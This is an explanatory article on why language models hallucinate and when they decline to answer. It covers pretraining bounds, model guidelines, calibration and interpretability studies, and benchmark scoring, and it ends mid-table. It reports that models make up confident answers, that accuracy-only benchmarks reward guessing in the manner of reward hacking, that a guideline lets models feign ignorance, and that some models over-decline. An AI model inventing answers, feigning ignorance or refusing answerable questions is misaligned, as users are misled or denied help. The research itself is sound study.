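# AI models that say they lack the data instead of making up an answer, and whether users trust them for it

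## What a model should do when it lacks the data

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. When the model lacks the data to answer a factual question, the chatbot can invent an answer that sounds plausible and confident but is false or unsupported by the model's data. Researchers call this a hallucination. The chatbot can also give a hedged answer, which is one that expresses doubt, or it can decline to answer and tell the user that it doesn't have the data.

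In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", adding that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. All three answers are wrong (the Production Guild of Great Britain uses the initials), and Claude's doesn't fit the letters. None of the chatbots searched the web, declined to answer, or asked where the user had seen the abbreviation. The test dates from November 2025, newer models have since replaced all three, and one question doesn't measure how often chatbots invent answers. But these answers are typical of invented ones in that they are specific and could easily be believed by anyone who doesn't know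 the right answer.

### Why fluent text is no sign of knowledge

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely token and adding it to the text. Developers set these probabilities mainly through pretraining. They run the model over huge amounts of text, without labels marking sentences as true or false, and adjust its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable.

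Whether a model can learn something this way depends on whether it follows a pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with pet photos. An algorithm trained on millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog" can learn to tell the two apart. If the labels are the pets' birthdays, it will keep making errors however good it is, because nothing in a photo indicates the date. Spelling and grammar follow patterns a model can learn, while a stranger's date of birth is as arbitrary as a pet's. The model has learned the style from billions of examples but may never have seen the date, so a sentence with an invented date has the same grammar and assured tone as one with the right date.

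Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose the plausible statements on some subject fall into a set V of valid ones, with "I don't know" among them, and a set E of errors. Now build a quiz. Half of its items come from the training text, which for the sake of argument contains no errors at all, and half are random picks from E. Any language model can sit this quiz: count an item as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as "error" otherwise. Then:

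error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the quiz. An error that passes as valid makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model has more than a 1/|E| chance of writing it. Valid statements that the model rates too low also lead to errors in what it writes. If the model gives low-rated statements about as much total probability as the training text does, the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, and the rest goes to errors. The term δ measures how far the model is from that match, and pretraining tends to make it small. With birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is small too, and a model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones has to write wrong ones.

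A further theorem shows that, for arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This draws on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things you have seen exactly once is a decent estimate of how much you have not seen. Cleaning the training text does not help, because the argument already assumes clean text. Adding many examples of "I don't know" does not help either.

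The theorem assumes a simplified setting and does not explain every made-up answer. Made-up references have been a notorious kind of hallucination, even though books and articles are mentioned repeatedly on personal pages and in other people's reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how the model stores information, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

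The bound also applies only to the pretrained model. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training. They train it on example dialogues and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or an automatic grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A grader can reward the model for declining to answer, which is why OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. But most of the tests on which developers compete give a guess a higher expected score than a blank answer.

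A model that guesses when it lacks the data can make many more errors while getting few more answers right. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. In figures that OpenAI published in September 2025, its o4-mini model declined 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right nearly as often, at 22%, but it declined 52% and got only 26% wrong. Outside a test, the harm from such errors depends on the question. A made-up capacity limit for an elevator is more dangerous than a made-up acronym, which is mostly harmless.

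### How data can be missing

The right response depends on what is missing. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives sample answers marked as compliant or as violations. The October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has an example for nearly every case.

The simplest case is a fact the model never learned. MD5 is a formula that turns any text into a string of 32 characters. A model may well have memorized the MD5 code of "hello", which appears in programming tutorials all over the web, but the code of "gremlin" is not widely published. If a user asks for the "gremlin" code, the model should say it is not sure and point to a tool that computes MD5 codes. If the model has a suitable tool, it should use it. For example, OpenAI wants a model asked for the population of Paraguay to search the web and give a figure with its date, because the number in the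 model's memory is probably old.

A fact can also be missing from material the user supplied. If a user uploads a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should say that it cannot read the label and ask for the medication's name. It should not guess that the pill is ibuprofen. Similarly, if a user asks about the notice period in a lease that has none, the model should say that the clause is missing and distinguish what leases usually contain from what this one contains.

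There are also questions that only insiders, or nobody, can answer, such as why Acme wants to buy XYZ when neither company has given a reason. In these cases, OpenAI wants the model to pass on what reports suggest, label the speculation as speculation, and say that there is no official confirmation.

Some questions rest on a false premise. If a user opens by saying the Earth is flat, the model should reply briefly that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere, and ask why the user brings it up. Lecturing the user counts as a violation. Premises that merely lack support are harder to catch. If someone asks why a minister resigned when the minister did not resign, a fluent explanation is a hallucination even if every other detail in it is true.

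Last, the request may leave out something that only the user can supply. "Who's on the roster of the giants?" could mean a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan, and the model should ask which, unless earlier conversations show which team the user means. But if the user asks about popular colleges in "Rochester", the model should assume Rochester, New York, state the assumption and answer. It is not obvious why the model should treat these requests differently. OpenAI's general rule is to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the user's time, and reasonable people will weigh these differently.

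A bare "I don't know" is rarely the best reply in these examples. OpenAI marks "I can't answer that" as a violation in the pill case, and does the same for a vague non-answer in the Acme case. For a hard competition math problem, "This question is too hard for me" is also a violation, while honestly reporting failed attempts and offering to continue is only a minor fault. One concern is over-declining, which means declining a question the model could have answered correctly. The other is leaving the user with nothing to do next.

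### Declining and refusing

A chatbot may also refuse a question it can answer, for instance because the answer would help someone build a weapon. Such a refusal has little to do with missing data, but the research literature often doesn't distinguish the two. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" for both. In its scheme, a system scores whether anyone could answer the query, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the query and response fit human values. Each score is between 0 and 1, and if any is 0, the system gives no answer.

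That makes sense for someone designing a whole assistant, but it is a problem for someone measuring whether a model can recognize its own ignorance. A model that refuses many harmless chemistry questions will seem to admit its limits more often without being any better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

A model can also claim ignorance to hide a refusal. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allows this in rare cases. If a straight answer would reveal dangerous or confidential information, the model should respond as if it did not have that information. In one example, a user tries to confirm a chemical weapon recipe, and a compliant answer is that the model is "not aware of any such applications". OpenAI calls this a lie of omission. A developer who builds a product on the model may also instruct it to claim not to know which model it runs on. Anthropic's corresponding document, *Claude's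 Constitution* (2026), instead requires Claude to be open about the fact that it is not helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector", though it may keep its reasons to itself. False claims of ignorance like these are rare in ordinary use, but a count of a model's "I don't know" answers may include a few of them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues cite a shorter ranking from the December 2025 version, which puts a correct answer first, no answer second, and a wrong answer last.

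Under the longer ranking, hedging is not a safe compromise. A wrong answer that begins with "I believe" still ranks below no answer, and a right answer ranks lower if it is hedged needlessly. In the MD5 example, adding "If I remember correctly" to the correct code for "hello" counts as a minor fault. The model should express doubt when doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and should express it more clearly when an error could do harm. It should use ordinary phrases and give percentages only if asked.

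All of this is default behavior. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list, in order, the five levels of authority a rule in the Spec can have, and the rule on expressing uncertainty has the lowest. A company that builds on the model can therefore instruct it to hedge less.

The ranking comes from the 2025 versions, and OpenAI has revised the document since. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a reorganization around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model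 Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them "philosophically and practically similar".

Anthropic reaches much the same position without ranking outcomes. In its constitution, it treats the matter as part of honesty, which it wants to function almost as an absolute rule. Claude should be "calibrated", which means acknowledging uncertainty or a lack of knowledge where relevant, and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. (In research, calibration is the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right.) Conveying too little confidence is therefore also a breach of honesty. Anthropic calls one version of this "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. OpenAI treats a needless hedge as slightly worse service, while Anthropic comes closer to treating it as a false statement about Claude.

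Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges on the web page presenting the constitution that Claude's behavior might not always live up to it. Neither company attaches numbers to its guidance. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom list OpenAI as an affiliation, call OpenAI's ranking "vague". The criticism is fair, because an order of preference doesn't specify how likely an answer must be to be right before it is worth giving. Asking a model to convey no more confidence than it has also assumes that it has a definite degree of confidence for its words to match.

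## Finding out whether a model can tell what it does not know

A model can convey the right amount of confidence only if something inside it tracks which facts it has learned. Pretraining doesn't require this tracking, because it rewards a model only for resembling its training text. The proof of the birthday bound shows how this reward leads models to invent dates and how later training can prevent it.

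### Where the birthday bound comes from

By the quiz theorem, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly twice the share of quiz items it misjudges. The birthday bound applies this theorem to what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer, picked at random from a fixed list, and no answer gives a clue to any other. In this setting, the training text contains no wrong answers, though it may include some "I don't know" responses.

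Suppose the text never gives the birthday of a man called Zdan. Nothing in training can depend on that date, so the proof can treat it as drawn at random after training, when the model's ratings of which dates are valid are already fixed. If the model rates all 365 dates as valid, it gets the true item right and every false one wrong, and if it rates none as valid, the 'reverse happens. True and false items carry equal weight in the quiz, so the model misjudges half of it in both cases, and Kalai and colleagues show that the average is also one half for anything in between. The lower bound on the error rate is about twice the share misjudged, so questions like this one count in full. The error rate is therefore at least about the chance that the next birthday statement concerns someone whose birthday the text never gave.

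Turing's estimate puts a number on that chance. It uses the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose question the text answers exactly once. The full bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the same mismatch term as in the quiz theorem. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 100 million birthday examples, 20% of them singletons, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, which leaves 18%, less δ. With only a million examples, they subtract more than 12 points, which leaves under 8%. The guarantee of "at least about 20%" therefore applies only to very large training sets.

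The model need not get the singletons themselves wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple learning algorithm that memorizes every birthday in the text, including those that occur once. For everyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as the text does and otherwise picks a random date. In the example with 100 million birthdays, its error rate is at most about 20%, so there is little room to improve the bound. All its errors concern people whose birthdays it never saw, and the singletons are only used to estimate how common such people are. Nearly all national capitals occur many times, so for them s is about zero and the bound does not imply any errors, and models do rarely get capitals wrong.

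The same algorithm shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't help. The model learns how often writers say they don't know a date, but that has little to do with whether the model has learned it.

### What the bound leaves open

The assumptions are strong, because real facts are seldom independent of each other, real text contains errors, and users don't ask about facts in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that dropping these assumptions should generally make errors more common. That seems right when the training text contains errors, but less obviously so when a model can partly infer some facts from others.

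Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in models small enough to control completely. They began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year). As they raised the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A false share of half the singleton rate can be consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns treated the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly.

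They then trained small neural language models on made-up biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training to make the models overconfident about some facts. This reduced hallucinations by roughly 40% in T5-Small, as the theory suggests. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucinations more common, and early repetition reduced them by only 8% to 10%.

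The 40% figure also applies to free writing, where the model can stick to people it has learned well. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-Small for a particular fact about a particular person, as a chatbot user would, it was about as inaccurate as before. Repetition does not make the model decline to answer.

The bound allows a model to make no errors if its δ is large enough. A model that gives the birthdays it has memorized and declines all others makes no errors, so in the example above its δ must be at least about 18 percentage points. Its δ is large because it says "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. OpenAI gave a simpler example in 2025, a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which says "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining penalizes this departure from the training text, but reinforcement learning can reward it, so the bound does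 not constrain a model that developers have trained to decline.

"Calibrated" has two meanings here. The δ in the bound measures how closely a model's writing matches its training text, while the other meaning concerns how closely a model's confidence matches its success rate. A model that declines to give any stranger's birthday writes quite unlike its training text, but it could still be perfectly accurate about its own chances of being right. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's confidence less accurate. Charts that OpenAI reprinted for GPT-4 show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its success rate before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterwards.

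So a model can avoid inventing birthdays, provided that it can tell which ones it has learned.

### Asking the model

In the classic experiments on this question, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models were well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assigned to answers closely matched how often those answers were correct. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, apparently because the models avoided that option. Models seem to be better at comparing answers than at recognizing that none of them is correct.

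For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability stayed around 50% and was not very informative. With twenty examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. On short-answer questions, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

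They also tried to get an estimate (called P(IK), for "I know") before the model gave any answer. They had the model answer each of a large set of trivia questions 30 times, then trained it to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be right.

The usual measure for such a signal is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the signal is higher for a random question the model can answer than for a random question it can't. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Because the AUROC measures only the order, a model that was 90% sure of everything it knew and 89% sure of everything it made up would get a perfect score, but would badly mislead anyone who took its percentages literally.

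On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. The version trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, but just 0.606 on completing story passages. Its calibration on the passages was also very poor, because it gave nearly all of them low scores. Adding story passages and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC on passages to 0.853 and fixed the calibration. This dependence on the training examples is a problem for anyone who builds on such a signal, since users will ask about things the examples did not cover.

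A model that predicts which questions it will answer correctly might have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The predictions therefore seem to draw partly on self-knowledge, though a good part of their accuracy may come from a sense of general difficulty.

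Other signals need no extra training. One is the probability the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes this probability as higher on facts that a model gets right than on facts it gets wrong. Another signal is disagreement between repeated answers. If you ask for a birthday ten times and get ten different dates, the model is probably guessing.

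Longer answers complicate this, because "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" differ in wording and agree in substance. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues applied to hallucinations in 2024, deals with that by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when all answers agree, and about 2.3 when ten answers fall into ten groups. (Kalai and colleagues use a simpler check with just two answers.)

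However, agreement among a model's answers does not prove that it knows the correct one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer is not always a random guess, and that models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it ten times out of ten, in which case the entropy of its answers is zero.

Models can be inconsistent when asked whether they know something. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) includes a case in which a model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but claimed ignorance when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the model admitted that it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. A couple of examples can't show how common this is, but they do show that a single "yes,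 I know" is weak evidence that a model knows the answer.

Models can make false claims that they identify as false when asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims. When the researchers asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Both models are now old, and the researchers chose the questions to provoke the problem. But the result suggests that models make some false statements because they stick to what they have already written, not because they lack the knowledge.

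### A switch for familiar names

More recently, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for the signal inside the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns that people can often interpret. Some of these patterns indicated whether the model recognized a person or thing as one it could recall facts about. Artificially strengthening them could make a model decline questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't. The patterns were found in a pretrained model but also affected whether the chat version declined to answer, so training a model to be an assistant seems to reuse an existing mechanism.

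In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced such a mechanism step by step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. When they had it continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which contains a name it did not recognize, the model wrote "Pickleball", but when they asked as a user in a chat, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him.

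A group of internal patterns that the researchers labeled "can't answer" drove the apology. The format of a chat is enough to activate these patterns, so they are on by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. The model has to suppress them to give an answer. When the question is about Michael Jordan, patterns for known names and known answers do this, and the model says basketball. When the researchers boosted the known-answer patterns for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those patterns for Jordan, it sometimes gave unsure replies.

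The switch can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't have the fact. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The known-name and known-answer patterns were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed these active patterns strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without this intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

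If this holds more widely, the risk of a made-up answer would be greater for people, companies or books that a model recognizes but has little information about than for those it doesn't recognize at all. Tests should therefore include obscure questions about famous subjects, since a test that uses only invented names could make the model look safer than it is.

The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that this account is incomplete. Boosting the "unknown name" patterns was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Interventions generally had to be far stronger than the model's natural activity to have interesting effects. The case studies cover only a handful of prompts, so they show that the mechanism exists but not what share of hallucinations it explains.

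### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured something similar across many questions and ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that typically open a declining reply, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know". They counted all other tokens as the start of an answer. Their margin is simple:

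margin = score of the strongest answering token − score of the strongest declining token

If the margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The first token predicts the rest of the response well, since the sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

The questions came from three collections. The first has questions that nobody can answer, such as those about future events or unsolved problems. The second pairs questions with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. The third has questions that require several documents to answer, one of which the researchers had removed. Each collection also has answerable questions for comparison.

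The mean AUROC of the margin was 0.811, and it ranged from 0.640 to 0.913 depending on the model and the collection. If you pick an answerable and an unanswerable question at random, the margin is higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. The models nevertheless leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination here is a failure of control, because the model has the information and doesn't act on it. This is only partly convincing, because an AUROC of 0.811 is well above chance but still leaves a good deal of overlap between the margins for the two kinds of question. The models also declined 32% of the answerable questions in the test set, so their errors were not simply due to a bias towards answering.

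To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial, or gate, to each attention head and each MLP sublayer. These are the two main kinds of building block in a language model: attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another, and MLP sublayers process it at each place. A gate can be anywhere from closed (0) to fully open (1). The procedure leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only the gates, in three steps:

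1. It sets the gates so that the margin rises on answerable questions and falls on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, it adds a constant pressure to open every gate.
3. Starting from the same settings again, it adds a constant pressure to close every gate.

If a part makes no difference to the decision, its gate closes under pressure to close and opens under pressure to open. Nguyen and colleagues count a part as promoting answers if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and as promoting declining if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. These two kinds of parts make up the circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of all parts. Parts that promote answers were more common in the earlier layers, and parts that promote declining came later. On one unanswerable question, the later layers of a small Qwen model pushed towards declining, but the margin was still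 +3.25 and the model answered.

The experiments do not cleanly support the idea of an early push toward answering and a correction that comes too late. Removing the answer-promoting parts made the models answer more, and switches from declining to answering were about nine times as common as the reverse. This mismatch comes partly from the labels, because the gates select parts that contribute more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. These parts may be better described as carrying the distinction between the two kinds of question. Removing them cut the AUROC by 0.17 on average.

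Moderately strengthening the parts of the model that promote declining reduced the share of unanswerable test questions it wrongly answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but over-declining rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. This makes a model more cautious about everything and hardly any better at telling when it should be cautious.

Adding a small separate network did improve results. It predicts from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on half of the questions, labeled as answerable or not, and tested it on the rest. The share of correct decisions to answer or decline rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and the AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.864. A network of the same size that used activity from randomly chosen parts of the model outside the circuit reached only about 69% correct. HaMI, an earlier detector that uses a model's full internal activity, reached about 79%.

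Most of the gain came from a drop in over-declining, from 32.0% to 12.7%. The improvement on unanswerable questions was much smaller. If half the test questions were unanswerable, which is consistent with the published averages, the models still answered about 25% of those with the added network, compared with about 30% without it. This makes the network very useful for a product that annoys users by declining too often, but only a modest step for one where a single invented answer can do serious harm. A developer could also set the cut-off more strictly and accept more over-declining in return.

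Semantic entropy did badly in the same comparison, with a mean AUROC of about 0.53, probably because of the task more than the method. Entropy is low both when a model consistently replies that nobody knows the answer and when it consistently gives the right one. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, so it is better suited to detecting a model that makes up a different birthday each time.

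### From small open models to frontier models

The main Commit-Abstain experiments don't include questions like Zdan's birthday, which have an answer that the model hasn't learned. Nguyen and colleagues studied questions that have no answer or lack the material needed for one, and they state that wrong answers to answerable questions are outside their scope. Recognizing that a question about the future has no answer yet may take only a general understanding of the question. Recognizing a gap in one's own memory is a different skill, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

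The tested models are also smaller than frontier models. Within each family, the larger models generally had a higher AUROC. The added network also helped two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, with an average gain of 6.3 percentage points on two more sets of questions. These results are encouraging, but frontier models differ in more than size. Many write out long reasoning before they reply, so a score taken before the first token could come too early to capture the decision to answer or decline. Their developers may also have trained them much harder to decline, which could strengthen the signal, change where it sits, or increase its effect on the model's response. The results on small models don't show which of these has happened.

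Outsiders also can't easily find out whether a closed model can tell what it does not know. The gating method requires full access to a model's internals, which developers of closed models normally keep private. Outsiders therefore have to judge these models by their replies, for instance by comparing repeated answers to the same question or checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on questions with known answers.

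## Setting how sure a model must be before it answers

If a model has a usable confidence figure of 60% for an answer, whether it should give that answer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Engineers faced this decision long before chatbots, in pattern recognition, where a system sorts inputs into classes and can reject the ones it is unsure about. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the rejection rule that gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections.

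### The answer threshold

For a language model, the rule takes two lines of algebra. Give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining, and take away L points for a wrong answer. L is the error penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L

Declining scores 0, so answering is better exactly when:

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. Kalai and colleagues use four penalties:

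| Error penalty L | Answer threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(The 2025 preprint from OpenAI pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. This is a slip, since a penalty of 2 gives 67%.)

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule in terms of c, the penalty for declining to answer when the penalty for an error is 1. The system should give its best guess if the probability that it is correct is above 1 − c. This is the same rule with c = 1/(1 + L), so c = 0.2 corresponds to L = 4 and a threshold of 80%. At that threshold, the system should answer whether the probability is 88% or 96%. A developer therefore only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value.

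*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff between wrong answers and refusals to answer when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input.

At L = 0, the threshold is zero and guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know". "I don't know" always scores 0, while at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. For example, a model that guesses "September 10" for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

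Some human exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. OpenAI lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. These exams state the deduction in their instructions, so students can work out when a guess is worth making.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

The SimpleQA figures that OpenAI published in 2025 show how much the penalty for wrong answers matters. If each wrong answer loses L points, o4-mini, with 24 right and 75 wrong answers per 100 questions, scores 24 − 75L, while gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 22 right and 26 wrong, scores 22 − 26L.

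| Error penalty L | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers (L = 0), o4-mini scores 2 points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini. It loses that lead once L passes about 0.04, a penalty of only a twenty-fifth of what a right answer earns. At L = 1 and L = 3, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores far higher than o4-mini, but a program that always prints "I don't know" scores higher than both.

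Declining every question scores higher than o4-mini once L passes about 0.32, and higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini once L passes about 0.85. A model scores higher than declining everything only if the share of its attempted answers that are right is above the threshold. That share is 24 out of 99 (24%) for o4-mini and 22 out of 48 (46%) for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Both models date from 2025, and many SimpleQA questions are obscure, so these scores illustrate the arithmetic and don't describe how current chatbots do on everyday questions.

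o4-mini had its 2-point lead because it guessed more, not because it knew more. Kalai and colleagues tested this by running o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA themselves. With no instructions about scoring, o4-mini again came out ahead, with 20.6% right against 16.0%. They then told both models that declining would earn nothing and that they should always give their best guess. GPT-5-mini went from declining 63.2% of questions to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini got 20.2%.

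GPT-5-mini's extra guesses added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so only about one in ten was right. They are worthwhile only if L is below about 0.1, and withholding them was the better choice when the model had not been asked to guess.

### What popular benchmarks reward

To see how common accuracy scoring is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed four influential leaderboards in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam are single tests. The four leaderboards covered ten benchmarks in total.

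Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Their tasks include multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics, instruction-following and software repair. In SWE-bench, a model that submits a broken patch scores the same as one that reports it could not find the bug.

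The exception is WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a hallucination, because under the grading instructions a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors can get a 5 or 6.

Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but a perfectly calibrated model can still give its user only false answers. This would happen if the model got every question wrong and attached 0% confidence to each answer.

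Ten benchmarks are a small sample. The HELM project alone contains hundreds of tests, and some of them accept "I don't know". In BBQ, a test of social bias, "I don't know" is the correct answer to many questions. Scoring has also changed slightly. Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so L = 1.

The survey supports the claim that the main scores favor guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from that. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two empirically. Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

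### Stating the penalty in the question

Error penalties are an old idea, but graders usually apply them without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, as opposed to a closed rubric, which leaves the scoring out. They want existing benchmarks to adopt open rubrics because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards developers care about.

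In the experiment, they described the penalty as a reward for declining, which they consider easier to understand. For the 75% threshold, they added text telling the model to decline if its chance of being right was below 75% and explaining that declining would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer. The scores are then 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the scoring for L = 3.

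They ran four frontier models of the time on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The aim was to see which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations:

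1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

Under the open rubric, the model must never decline at L = 0, so the last two steps change and the model picks the better of its two answers. Each cell below gives the mean score without the check, then with it.

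| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
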